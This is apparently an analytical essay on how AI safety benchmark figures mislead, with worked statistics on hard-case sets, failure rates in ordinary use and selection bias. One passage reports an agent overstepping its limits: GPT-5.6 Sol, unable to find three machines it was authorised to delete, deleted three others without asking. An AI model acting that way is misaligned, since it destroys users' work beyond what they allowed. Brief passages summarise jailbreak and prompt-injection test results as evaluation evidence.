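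Even accurate numbers can mislead readers who don't know how the test cases were chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported all three pairs of test scores correctly but didn't mention that OpenAI had picked difficult cases. Its readers could easily have concluded that ChatGPT used to mishandle most conversations about psychosis.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* was more careful and named both baselines. The 65% to 80% reductions were relative to August's ChatGPT, and the 39% to 52% reductions found by clinicians were relative to GPT-4o. It then suggested that the clinicians' figures showed OpenAI "still has a ways to go". That may be true, but a relative reduction doesn't show how common undesired responses still are. A 39% reduction could mean that they fell from 50% to about 30% or from 5% to about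 3%.

### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the following spring, gives readers less information. It describes changes meant to help ChatGPT detect danger that builds up gradually, either within one long conversation or across several. To help with signs spread across several conversations, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier conversations that the model can use when a serious risk arises.

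OpenAI reported that in long single conversations, "safe-response performance improved by 50%" on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, it improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. The tests used challenging cases written to resemble high-risk situations. OpenAI didn't publish the old or new rates or the number of test conversations, though it reported evaluating the quality of the safety summaries more than 4,000 times.

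An improvement of 50% could mean any of the following:

| What "improved by 50%" might mean | Safe responses | Failure rate | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses rose by half, from a low start | 40% to 60% | 60% to 40% | 33% |
| Safe responses rose by half, from a higher start | 60% to 90% | 40% to 10% | 75% |
| Safe responses rose by 50 points | 40% to 90% | 60% to 10% | 83% |
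| Failures fell by half | 40% to 70% | 60% to 30% | 50% |

OpenAI says the model became "substantially more likely" to recognise the danger and respond appropriately. This suggests that the percentage is a rise in safe responses rather than a fall in failures, but it doesn't show whether the rise is relative or in percentage points.

Even if the rise is relative, the reduction in failures depends on the starting rate. When a pass rate p rises by a share g of itself, failures fall by a fraction g × p ÷ (1 − p). A 50% relative rise cuts failures by less than 6% if the model started at 10% safe responses, and eliminates them if it started at two thirds.

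For the same reason, readers can't assume that the update helped more with suicide and self-harm (50%) than with harm to others (16%). If 80% of responses on harm to others were safe before the update, a 16% rise would bring that to about 93% and remove 64% of the failures. If 40% of responses on suicide and self-harm were safe, a 50% rise would bring that to 60% and remove only a third of the failures.

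OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published ten days earlier, gives the model scores of 87.8% on the self-harm Production Benchmarks and 91.3% on self-harm conversations with simulated users. Neither can be the missing starting point if the 39% is a rise in the score, because even a 39% relative rise from 87.8% would give 122%. To stay within 100%, the score must have started at 72% or lower, or at 61% or lower if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either the May tests were harder than those in the card, or the 39% is a fall in failures, which would take a score of 87.8% to about 92.6%. OpenAI doesn't say which.

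An independent evaluation from August 2026 is much easier to convert because it gives rates for both older and newer models. Transluce tested 77 model variants on conversations with 157 simulated users in mental health crises, many of them written as difficult edge cases. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, and the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The smallest improvement within those ranges is from 69% to 36%, which is 33 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 48%. The largest is from 82% to 2%, which is 80 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 98%.

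## Comparing hard-case scores with failure rates in ordinary use

To learn whether an improvement carries over from hard cases to ordinary use, researchers have to measure the same models on hard cases and in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in nine categories of forbidden content. The comparison matters in practice because OpenAI uses its hard-case set, Challenging Prompts, to help decide whether to launch a model.

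The researchers estimated the rates in ordinary use from random samples of real ChatGPT conversations after each release, with about 700,000 for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for each of the others. An AI grader judged one reply in each conversation. The samples leave out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers took the hard-case rates from the scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card, but recalculated those for GPT-5 because OpenAI had changed the grader since that model came out.

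### How far apart the two rates are

These are the results for GPT-5.4. The last column is the hard-case rate, converted to failures per 100,000, divided by the rate in ordinary use. For sexual content, the hard-case rate of 6.7% is 6,700 per 100,000, which is about 60 times the ordinary-use rate of 110.2.

| Category | Failure rate on hard cases | Failures per 100,000 turns in ordinary use | Hard-case rate ÷ ordinary rate |
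|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (gore) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single number converts hard-case scores into failure rates in ordinary use. Dividing every hard-case score by 60 would give the right rate for sexual content but a rate 20 times too high for gore.

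The ratio of the hard-case failure rate to the ordinary-use failure rate differs between categories partly because only the ordinary-use rate depends on how often a topic comes up. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the hard cases in each of two categories, and on 1% of the ordinary turns where either topic comes up. If one topic comes up in 1 turn out of 100 and the other in 1 out of 10,000, the model will fail 10 times per 100,000 turns on the first and 0.1 times on the second. The ratios would be 1,000 and 100,000, although the model handles both topics equally well.

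The hard-case set ranks the categories differently from ordinary use. GPT-5.4's second-worst category on the set was gore, which came fifth in ordinary use. Sexual content came third on the set but first in ordinary use, by a wide margin. Which ranking matters depends on the harm. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, cares little whether a jailbreak can produce hateful statements as long as they are rare in practice. For that purpose, the ordinary-use rate of 39 per 100,000 is the relevant figure, and the 5.7% from the hard-case set is of little use. If a harm is so serious that a single case matters, the hard-case failures deserve attention however rare they are.

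The two zeros are the easiest scores to misread. GPT-5.4 passed every hard case on non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes such as fraud) but still failed about once in 9,000 turns with real users. A perfect score can't rule out failures that rare. If a model passes all of n randomly drawn conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With 300 conversations, the limit is 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. Even a random sample would need about 26,000 conversations without a failure to make a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 implausible. Hard-case sets need far fewer conversations, but they reveal only the kinds of weakness their selection rule captures.

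The ratio also changes from model to model within a category. In the hate category, the hard-case rate was about 1,000 times the ordinary rate for GPT-5, 420 times for GPT-5.1, 120 times for GPT-5.2 and 150 times for GPT-5.4. A reader who applied GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2 would have expected about 2 failures per 100,000 turns, but the researchers found 18.

### Fitting a conversion for each category

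Williams and colleagues tried something more flexible than a fixed ratio. For each category, they fitted this relationship to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(q) = α × log(x) + β

- x is the failure rate on the hard-case set.
- q is the failure rate in ordinary use.
- α shows how strongly the two rates move together. If α is 1, halving x halves q. If α is 0, x has no bearing on q. If α is negative, q rises when x falls.
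- β sets the overall level.

They then put GPT-5.4's hard-case score into each formula to forecast its failure rate in ordinary use. The table compares these forecasts with the rate the researchers later measured and with the simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. All figures are failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Forecast from hard-case scores | GPT-5.2's rate |
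|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence (gore) | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Seven of the nine forecasts from hard-case scores were within roughly a factor of two of the actual rate. But GPT-5.2's rate was the better forecast in five categories and almost as good in the other four, so assuming that nothing had changed would have been slightly more accurate overall than using the hard-case scores.

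The forecasts were least accurate for the two categories with perfect scores. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 and the measured rate was 11.4, about 16 times the forecast. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added half a failure to each count before fitting. This makes the forecast for a perfect score depend on the number of conversations in the set. The forecast of 0.7 suggests that this category had about 300. The same perfect score would have given a forecast of about 1.8 with 100 conversations and about 0.3 with 1,000.

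The sexual content forecast has a different problem. Across the three earlier models, the hard-case rate and the ordinary rate moved in opposite directions, so refitting the line to the published figures gives an α of about −1. With a negative α, the formula predicts fewer failures in ordinary use when the hard-case score gets worse. GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard cases, so the formula forecast an improvement, but failures in ordinary use rose by about a quarter. Violent wrongdoing also has a negative α, of about −0.6.

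Three models are very few for fitting a formula with two adjustable numbers, and more data might produce better fits. But the researchers didn't bias the test against the method. After seeing the results, they found and corrected an error in their hard-case forecasts, which made the forecasts more accurate.

### Whether the two rates move together

The claim in a safety update is usually just that the new model is better than the old one, which is more modest than any of these forecasts. It could be true in ordinary use even if a model's hard-case score doesn't indicate how often the model fails there. GPT-5.2 is a useful test because it scored better than GPT-5.1 in every hard-case category where there was room to improve.

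| Category | Hard-case failure rate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Change | Failures per 100,000 turns in ordinary use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 to 7.2 | −23% |
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 to 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 to 24.9 | +26% |
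| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 to 88.7 | +67% |
| Violence (gore) | 14.5% to 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 to 11.4 | +1% |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 to 5.0 | −9% |
| Extremism | 0% to 0% | none | 2.0 to 0.8 | −60% |

The failure rate on hard cases fell in eight categories, and in each of them the rate in ordinary use fell by less or rose. The two changes were closest for non-violent wrongdoing, where the hard-case rate fell by 53% and the ordinary-use rate by 44%. For sexual content, the hard-case rate fell while the ordinary-use rate rose by two thirds.

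Hard-case scores sometimes understate a change in ordinary use rather than exaggerate it. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on harassment rose by 22% on the hard cases but more than doubled in ordinary use. The failure rate on hate rose by 36% on the hard cases and by 233% in ordinary use.

Across the three model changes and nine categories, the hard-case scores moved in the same direction as the ordinary rates in 16 of 27 comparisons. Some of the mismatches mean little. On self-harm, for example, the ordinary rate went from 5.6 to 5.5 failures per 100,000 conversations between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Both rates correspond to about 11 failures in a sample of 200,000 conversations, so chance could easily have produced the difference or hidden a larger one.

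The 13 comparisons in which the ordinary rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 are a fairer test of the scores. The scores moved in the right direction in 7 of them. Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where all four models had perfect scores, so the test couldn't detect the ordinary rate's changes from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6. In the other three misses (violent wrongdoing twice and sexual content once), the score moved in the wrong direction.

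Excluding ties, the hard-case scores were right about the direction of a large change 7 times out of 10. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence that a hard-case score can predict even the direction. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model gave the right direction in 12 of all 13 cases, including the ties.

Even this record depends on which version of the scores one uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives new hard-case scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's failure rate on sexual content involving minors is now 5.2%, up from 0.9% in the earlier scores, so its improvement over GPT-5.1 shrinks from 90% to 38%. GPT-5.1's failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing falls from 16.3% in the earlier scores to 1.0% in the new ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

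The new scores also reverse two of the comparisons between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the March card, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, matching the rise in failures in ordinary use. In the April card, GPT-5.4 scored better in both categories. If the researchers had used the April scores for these two models, the hard-case set would have correctly predicted 5 of the 13 large changes.

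Failure rates in tests with simulated users can also fall while those in ordinary use rise. OpenAI's March card includes simulated-user results for emotional reliance and mental health, which are not among the 27 comparisons. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.2 failed in 4.7% of its replies to deliberately difficult simulated users and GPT-5.4 in 1.5%, a relative reduction of 68%. In ordinary use, Williams and colleagues measured a rise from 12.6 to 32.1 failures per 100,000 turns. On mental health, the simulated rate fell from 2.5% to 1.5%, while the rate in ordinary use rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 turns.

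#### Changes in what users ask

The failure rate in ordinary use depends on both the model and the conversations people have with it, and both can change at once. The hard-case score may therefore still measure the model accurately when the two rates disagree.

Sexual content in GPT-5.2 seems to be an example. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.1's users, GPT-5.2 produced about 38 failures per 100,000 turns and GPT-5.1 about 56, so the newer model did better, as it had on the hard cases. But when they replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's own users, its rate was about 100. The model hadn't changed between those two runs, so the conversations probably account for most of the difference. GPT-5.2's earlier replies, which are part of the later conversations, may have contributed to it.

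GPT-5.2 may well handle a given request for sexual content better than GPT-5.1, but it was false to say that ChatGPT's users were now seeing less forbidden sexual content, so the wording of a claim matters.

Failure rates in ordinary use also change when the model stays the same. In many categories, the researchers found that rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation. A single before-and-after comparison of these rates therefore needs some caution too.

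Comparing ordinary failure rates from two documents can mislead. In April, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed its forecasting method so much in between that it could no longer check the April figures, so the apparent 85% reduction is unreliable. When it applied the new method to both models, harassment did not change significantly. The only significant changes were a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad mental health replies. On the hard-case set, only gore stood out.

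### Why the rate within relevant conversations is missing

Many readers, such as parents or regulators, may most want to know how often ChatGPT responds badly when someone is in trouble. That rate is the number of failures in conversations where the risk arises, divided by all the replies in those conversations. A hard-case rate doesn't measure this because it covers only hard cases, and a rate per 100,000 turns doesn't either because it also counts unrelated requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas.

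The failure rate among messages that show emotional attachment cannot be calculated from two published figures. GPT-5.4 had 32.1 emotional reliance failures per 100,000 turns, or 0.0321% of turns. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 107%, but a failure rate cannot exceed 100%.

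Rounding could bring the answer just below 100%, but the calculation would still be flawed because its two figures count different things. The October estimate counts messages in which the user seems attached to ChatGPT, while the failure rate counts replies in which the model encourages harmful dependence. A model can do that to someone who has shown no sign of attachment. For example, if it answers a homework question and adds that the student doesn't need friends when they can talk to it, the reply counts in the numerator, but the message may not count in the denominator.

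The overall failure rate is really a sum of two parts:

overall rate = s × r + (1 − s) × r′

- s is the share of turns in which the user shows signs of the risk.
- r is the failure rate in those turns, which is the rate readers want.
- r′ is the failure rate in all other turns.

When s is tiny, even a very small r′ can account for most failures. Suppose s is 0.03% and the model fails in 10% of the relevant turns. Those turns would then produce only 3 of the 32 failures per 100,000 turns. The other 29 would come from the remaining 99.97% of turns, at a rate of about one failure in every 3,400. Some of those could be mistakes by the grader. We can't tell this situation apart from one in which r is 50% by looking only at the overall rate.

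The two figures also come from different times, models and samples. The October estimate predates GPT-5.4 by more than four months, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. Williams and colleagues studied only the Thinking models and excluded several kinds of traffic.

The same division for mental health gives an impossible failure rate of 200%. OpenAI's June forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was that about 0.02% of turns would contain a bad mental health reply, but its October estimate was that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

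A failure rate calculated by dividing failures per turn by the share of messages on a topic can't be trusted just because it is below 100%. GPT-5.4 had 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, and OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a plausible failure rate of 7.4%. Yet GPT-5.4 failed on only 1.3% of the hard cases about self-harm. This would mean that the model did worse in ordinary conversations about suicide than in ones OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The numerator and the denominator probably don't match.

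OpenAI could calculate the rate properly by labelling both the users' messages and the model's replies in the same sample. It has not published a rate calculated this way for GPT-5.4.

### From failure rates to numbers of people

Whether a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is negligible depends on how many replies ChatGPT sends, but OpenAI's October post gives only shares of users and messages. The Sky News story discussed earlier reported that 1.2 million people a week have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI put that group at 0.15% of weekly users, so ChatGPT had about 800 million users a week at the time.

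The number of messages per user is harder to find, but OpenAI's percentages imply a minimum. The 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania came from about 0.07% of weekly users. If each of those users sent at least one such message, then ChatGPT's users as a whole sent an average of at least seven messages each. Allowing for rounding in both percentages lowers that minimum to about four. If OpenAI counted users' messages and each received a reply, ChatGPT sent at least 3.2 billion replies a week.

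The table shows what GPT-5.4's failure rates would mean at that volume.

| Category | Failures per 100,000 turns | Failing replies per week |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 118,000 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 1.0 million |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 3.5 million |

These numbers show the scale and are not estimates of what happened in any particular week. Most importantly, they apply the rates for one Thinking model to all of ChatGPT, which also runs other models. They also combine a user count from October 2025 with failure rates from March 2026.

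The way a developer presents a rate can hide how many failures it implies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy. At 3.2 billion replies a week, the remaining 0.0466% is about 1.5 million. OpenAI expected users to see fewer bad replies than the forecast implies, because its other safeguards can stop a reply after the model writes it.

One person may receive several failing replies. The 118,000 failing self-harm replies a week in the first row of the table would affect 118,000 people if each went to a different person, but about 12,000 if each affected person received ten. Some clustering is likely, since a person in crisis may return to the subject many times. This repetition also makes the average rate a poor guide to that person's risk, because the chance of at least one failure rises with each reply, as it does with repeated jailbreak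 attempts. At an independent 1% risk per reply, someone in crisis who received 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of at least one failing reply.

Applying hard-case failure rates to all messages gives absurd results. GPT-5.4's 1.3% failure rate on hard self-harm cases would mean 42 million failures a week, but by OpenAI's estimate only about 1.6 million messages a week would show any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent.

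A subtler mistake is to apply the percentage improvement on hard cases to the failure rate in ordinary use. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 produced forbidden sexual content involving minors in 9.4 of every 100,000 turns. At 3.2 billion replies a week, the 90% reduction on the hard-case set would suggest that GPT-5.2 prevented about 270,000 such replies a week. The reduction calculated from the rates measured in ordinary use is about 70,000 a week.

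## Why cases chosen for an old model's failures exaggerate the gain

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on OpenAI's hard cases fell in eight categories, and in all eight it improved by more than the failure rate in ordinary use. Such a gap can come from changes in what users ask or from how the developer builds the test. If the cases come from the old model's failures, the new model will tend to look safer than the old one even when the two are equally safe and the grader makes no mistakes.

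### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations from ordinary use, the old model often fails on 100 (type A) and occasionally fails on another 100 (type B). The new model occasionally fails on type A and often fails on type B. Neither model ever fails on the rest.

| | Type A | Type B | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Old model's chance of failing | 50% | 10% | 0.6% |
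| New model's chance of failing | 10% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Old model's expected failures | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| New model's expected failures | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The two models are equally safe, with 60 failures each. Suppose the developer runs the old model once, collects the 60 conversations it failed and uses them as a test set. About 50 of them will be type A and about 10 type B.

The developer then runs both models on this set. The old model fails on half of the 50 type A conversations and a tenth of the 10 type B ones, for a total of 26 failures, or 43%. The new model fails on a tenth of type A and half of type B, for a total of 10 failures, or 17%. The developer can truthfully report that failures on the test fell by 62%, but users will get as many bad replies as before.

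The old model failed on all 60 conversations the first time and on only 26 the second time. This is regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. Each original failure was partly bad luck, so many of them didn't recur. A developer who counts the original failures instead of rerunning the old model will report a drop from 100% to 17%.

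Rerunning the old model removes the effect of bad luck, but the set still has five type A conversations for every type B one, while ordinary use has equal numbers of each. A set built from the new model's failures would have the opposite mix and give the opposite result.

| How the developer chose the cases | Old model fails | New model fails | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of ordinary use | 0.6% | 0.6% | none |
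| Old model's failures, original replies counted | 100% | 17% | 83% fall |
| Old model's failures, old model rerun | 43% | 17% | 62% fall |
| New model's failures, new model rerun | 17% | 43% | 160% rise |

### The general formula

Let p be the old model's chance of failing on a particular conversation and q the new model's chance. E[ ] means the average over all conversations in ordinary use, so E[p] and E[q] are the two models' ordinary failure rates.

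A conversation enters the set if the old model fails on it once, which happens with probability p. Out of N conversations, about N × E[p] enter. For a conversation to enter and then fail again on the rerun, the old model must fail twice, which has probability p × p if the two attempts are independent. The new model fails on a conversation that entered with probability p × q. Dividing the expected failures by the expected size of the set gives the two scores:

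old model's failure rate on the set = E[p²] ÷ E[p]

new model's failure rate on the set = E[pq] ÷ E[p]

In the example, E[p] is 0.006, E[p²] is 0.0026 and E[pq] is 0.001, which gives 43% and 17% again.

How much the old model's failure rate falls on the rerun depends on how concentrated its failures are. If it had the same 0.6% chance of failing on every conversation, which ones it failed on would be pure luck, and its failure rate would drop from 100% to 0.6%. If it always failed on 60 particular conversations and never on any others, its failure rate would stay at 100%.

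The bias between two equally safe models depends on how much their weaknesses differ. When E[p²] and E[q²] are equal, as in the example, the gap between their scores on the set is exactly:

½ × E[(p − q)²] ÷ E[p]

This is never negative, so on average the set can't favour the old model. It is zero only if the two models are equally likely to fail on each conversation.

The imbalance gets worse if developers keep only conversations that the old model fails repeatedly, as some may do to try to remove the luck. If the old model must fail a conversation three times for it to be included, type A conversations outnumber type B ones by 125 to 1, and the scores become about 50% for the old model and 10% for the new one.

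#### When the test understates the gain

Selection doesn't distort the relative reduction if the new model cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion everywhere. If the new model's chance of failure is half the old model's on every conversation, failures fall by half both on the test set and in ordinary use.

A set chosen this way can even make a real gain look too small. Suppose the old model fails on 50% of 100 hard conversations and 5% of 1,000 others, for 100 failures. An update lowers the failure rate on the hard ones to 40% and eliminates failures on the rest, so 40 failures remain, a fall of 60%. But the hard conversations make up half of the set, because they produced half of the old model's failures. If the old model is run again on the set, it fails 27.5% of the time, and the updated model fails 20% of the time, a fall of only 27%.

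Cases chosen for an old model's failures therefore tend to exaggerate the gain, but they do not always do so. Exaggeration is likely when a developer concentrates on the old model's worst failures, or when the new model has its own weaknesses.

### Failures that only the new model makes

In the first example, type B conversations account for 50 of the new model's 60 failures but make up only 10 of the 60 conversations in the set. If the old model had never failed on type B, the set would contain none of them. In ordinary use, the new model would then have 60 failures to the old model's 50, which is 20% more, but the test would show the failure rate falling by 80%, from 50% to 10%.

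New models can fail in new ways. Calculator hacking, a form of misbehaviour that OpenAI looks for in ChatGPT, first emerged in GPT-5.1 Thinking, so a test set built from earlier models' failures could not have included it.

GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found this by having both models continue real coding tasks from inside the company and by monitoring Sol's use there. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down their running processes and deleted working files. GPT-5.5 sometimes overstepped too, but a test built from its failures would have included few of the situations in which only Sol did.

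OpenAI took the starting points for these replays from internal use of both GPT-5.5 and a pre-final version of Sol, so the sample could include situations that arise mainly with the newer model.

### Evidence from older language tests

Researchers met this problem before chatbots were common, when language models began to score too high on tests of reading and common sense. Some responded by removing questions that were easy for an existing model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects comparisons between models.

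The researchers used 18 models and four tests. In two of the tests, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each source model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions. They discarded every question that the classifiers answered correctly too often and kept the rest as a hard set for that model. Then they ran all 18 models on each hard set.

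Filtering made the tests harder. On one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

Filtering also hurt the source model most. The researchers ranked the 18 models on the full test and again on the filtered one, and almost every model dropped several places when it was the source. None rose, and the weakest models couldn't drop because they were already at the bottom. The researchers trained each base model separately for filtering and for taking the test, so the handicap extends to close relatives of the source model.

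The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of source model. This is weaker evidence of bias, because on the sentence tests the strongest filters left nearly all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, where a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. On the everyday-situation tests, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But luck doesn't explain why the source models consistently fell.

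Phang and colleagues found signs of the same handicap in tests that people had written while trying to fool a particular model. On two rounds of one such test, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues could check only two such models, so they drew no firm conclusion.

Human annotators also disagreed more about the questions that survived filtering. The same could happen with safety tests. If a developer collects replies that one grader marked as failures, some will be borderline cases that another grader would have passed, and those count against the old model too.

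These models were small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they chose from fixed answers. Choosing cases that an old model failed exaggerates the gain for a chatbot in the same way, but the size of the effect may differ.

The advantage a new model gets from cases chosen for an old model's failures can be too small to make the new model look better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives Production Benchmarks scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol in eight categories, and Sol did worse in four of them. On gore, its failure rate was 29%, against 20% for GPT-5.1. Either the set contains few failures specific to GPT-5.1, or Sol is so much worse in those categories that the advantage doesn't make up the difference.

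### Jailbreaks written for earlier models

The selection effect should be especially strong when an attacker searches for prompts that defeat one model and the developer then tries them on another, as in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
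| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The margins of error are about 5 points or less, so chance can't explain the difference between the generations. But 5.8% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol resists jailbreaks in general, and OpenAI warns that the older models' results don't represent their performance in real traffic.

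That warning was missing when OpenAI first published one of the figures. Two days before the system card came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't mention that the attackers had aimed the prompts at earlier models. (OpenAI at least didn't pick the most flattering result, because cybersecurity shows the smallest gain of the five categories.)

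In principle, selection alone could produce scores like these. Each model might have its own weaknesses, so that a prompt that defeats one rarely defeats another. Astra would then refuse nearly all of these prompts even if a determined attacker could find just as many that worked on it. The fixed test can't rule this out, so tests in which Astra had no such advantage provide better evidence.

In OpenAI's multi-turn test, attackers adapt to whichever model they face, and Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test. OpenAI did not use these attackers in training and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use.

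Gray Swan, the security company that also tests Anthropic's models, provided another check. It ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, all prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, against Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a relative reduction of 69%. The attacks came from the first months of 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so they were probably not chosen for defeating Sol in particular. However, OpenAI notes that Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement.

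Results on OpenAI's other refusal tests are mixed. On severe biology requests, the failure rate fell from 5.7% for Sol to 0.2% for Astra, which agrees with the jailbreak results. On a set of cybersecurity requests labelled "Production Chat", the failure rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. It also rose slightly on one set of simulated agent tasks and fell on another. Astra can be harder to jailbreak than Sol and still be no better at handling cybersecurity requests made without a jailbreak.

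Together, these results make it very likely that Astra is more robust than Sol. They don't support a specific claim such as "Astra is 17 times better at refusing biology jailbreaks", which a reader could get by dividing 97.3% by 5.8%.

### Errors that users flagged

OpenAI's factuality tests on user-flagged conversations, described earlier, show the pattern the formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5, but it repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

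GPT-5.5's failure rate is 100% on the conversations flagged for its own errors, because they were chosen for those errors. Rerunning the model on them would lower that rate, but the sample would still overrepresent conversations in which it tends to make the flagged error. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.5, so we don't know how much this selection raises its measured failure rate.

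Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* called the model the company's "most factual model yet" because, on prompts where users had flagged errors, its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. Its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The second figure is smaller partly because one response can contain several false claims, so removing a third of them still leaves many responses with at least one. Neither figure measures how much less often users will encounter an error, because OpenAI measured both only on prompts where users had already flagged one.

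User-flagged cases don't always show the larger gain. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, VentureBeat reported that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) had fallen by 22.5% on a test based on user feedback and by 26.8% on questions about high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, both with web search. The two tests cover different subjects, so selection may still have had an effect, but something else evidently mattered more.

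### Training on similar cases

A developer that finds a set of failures will normally train the next model to avoid them. If it then tests that model on the same conversations, or on others like them, the score will measure how well the model learned those cases but not how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

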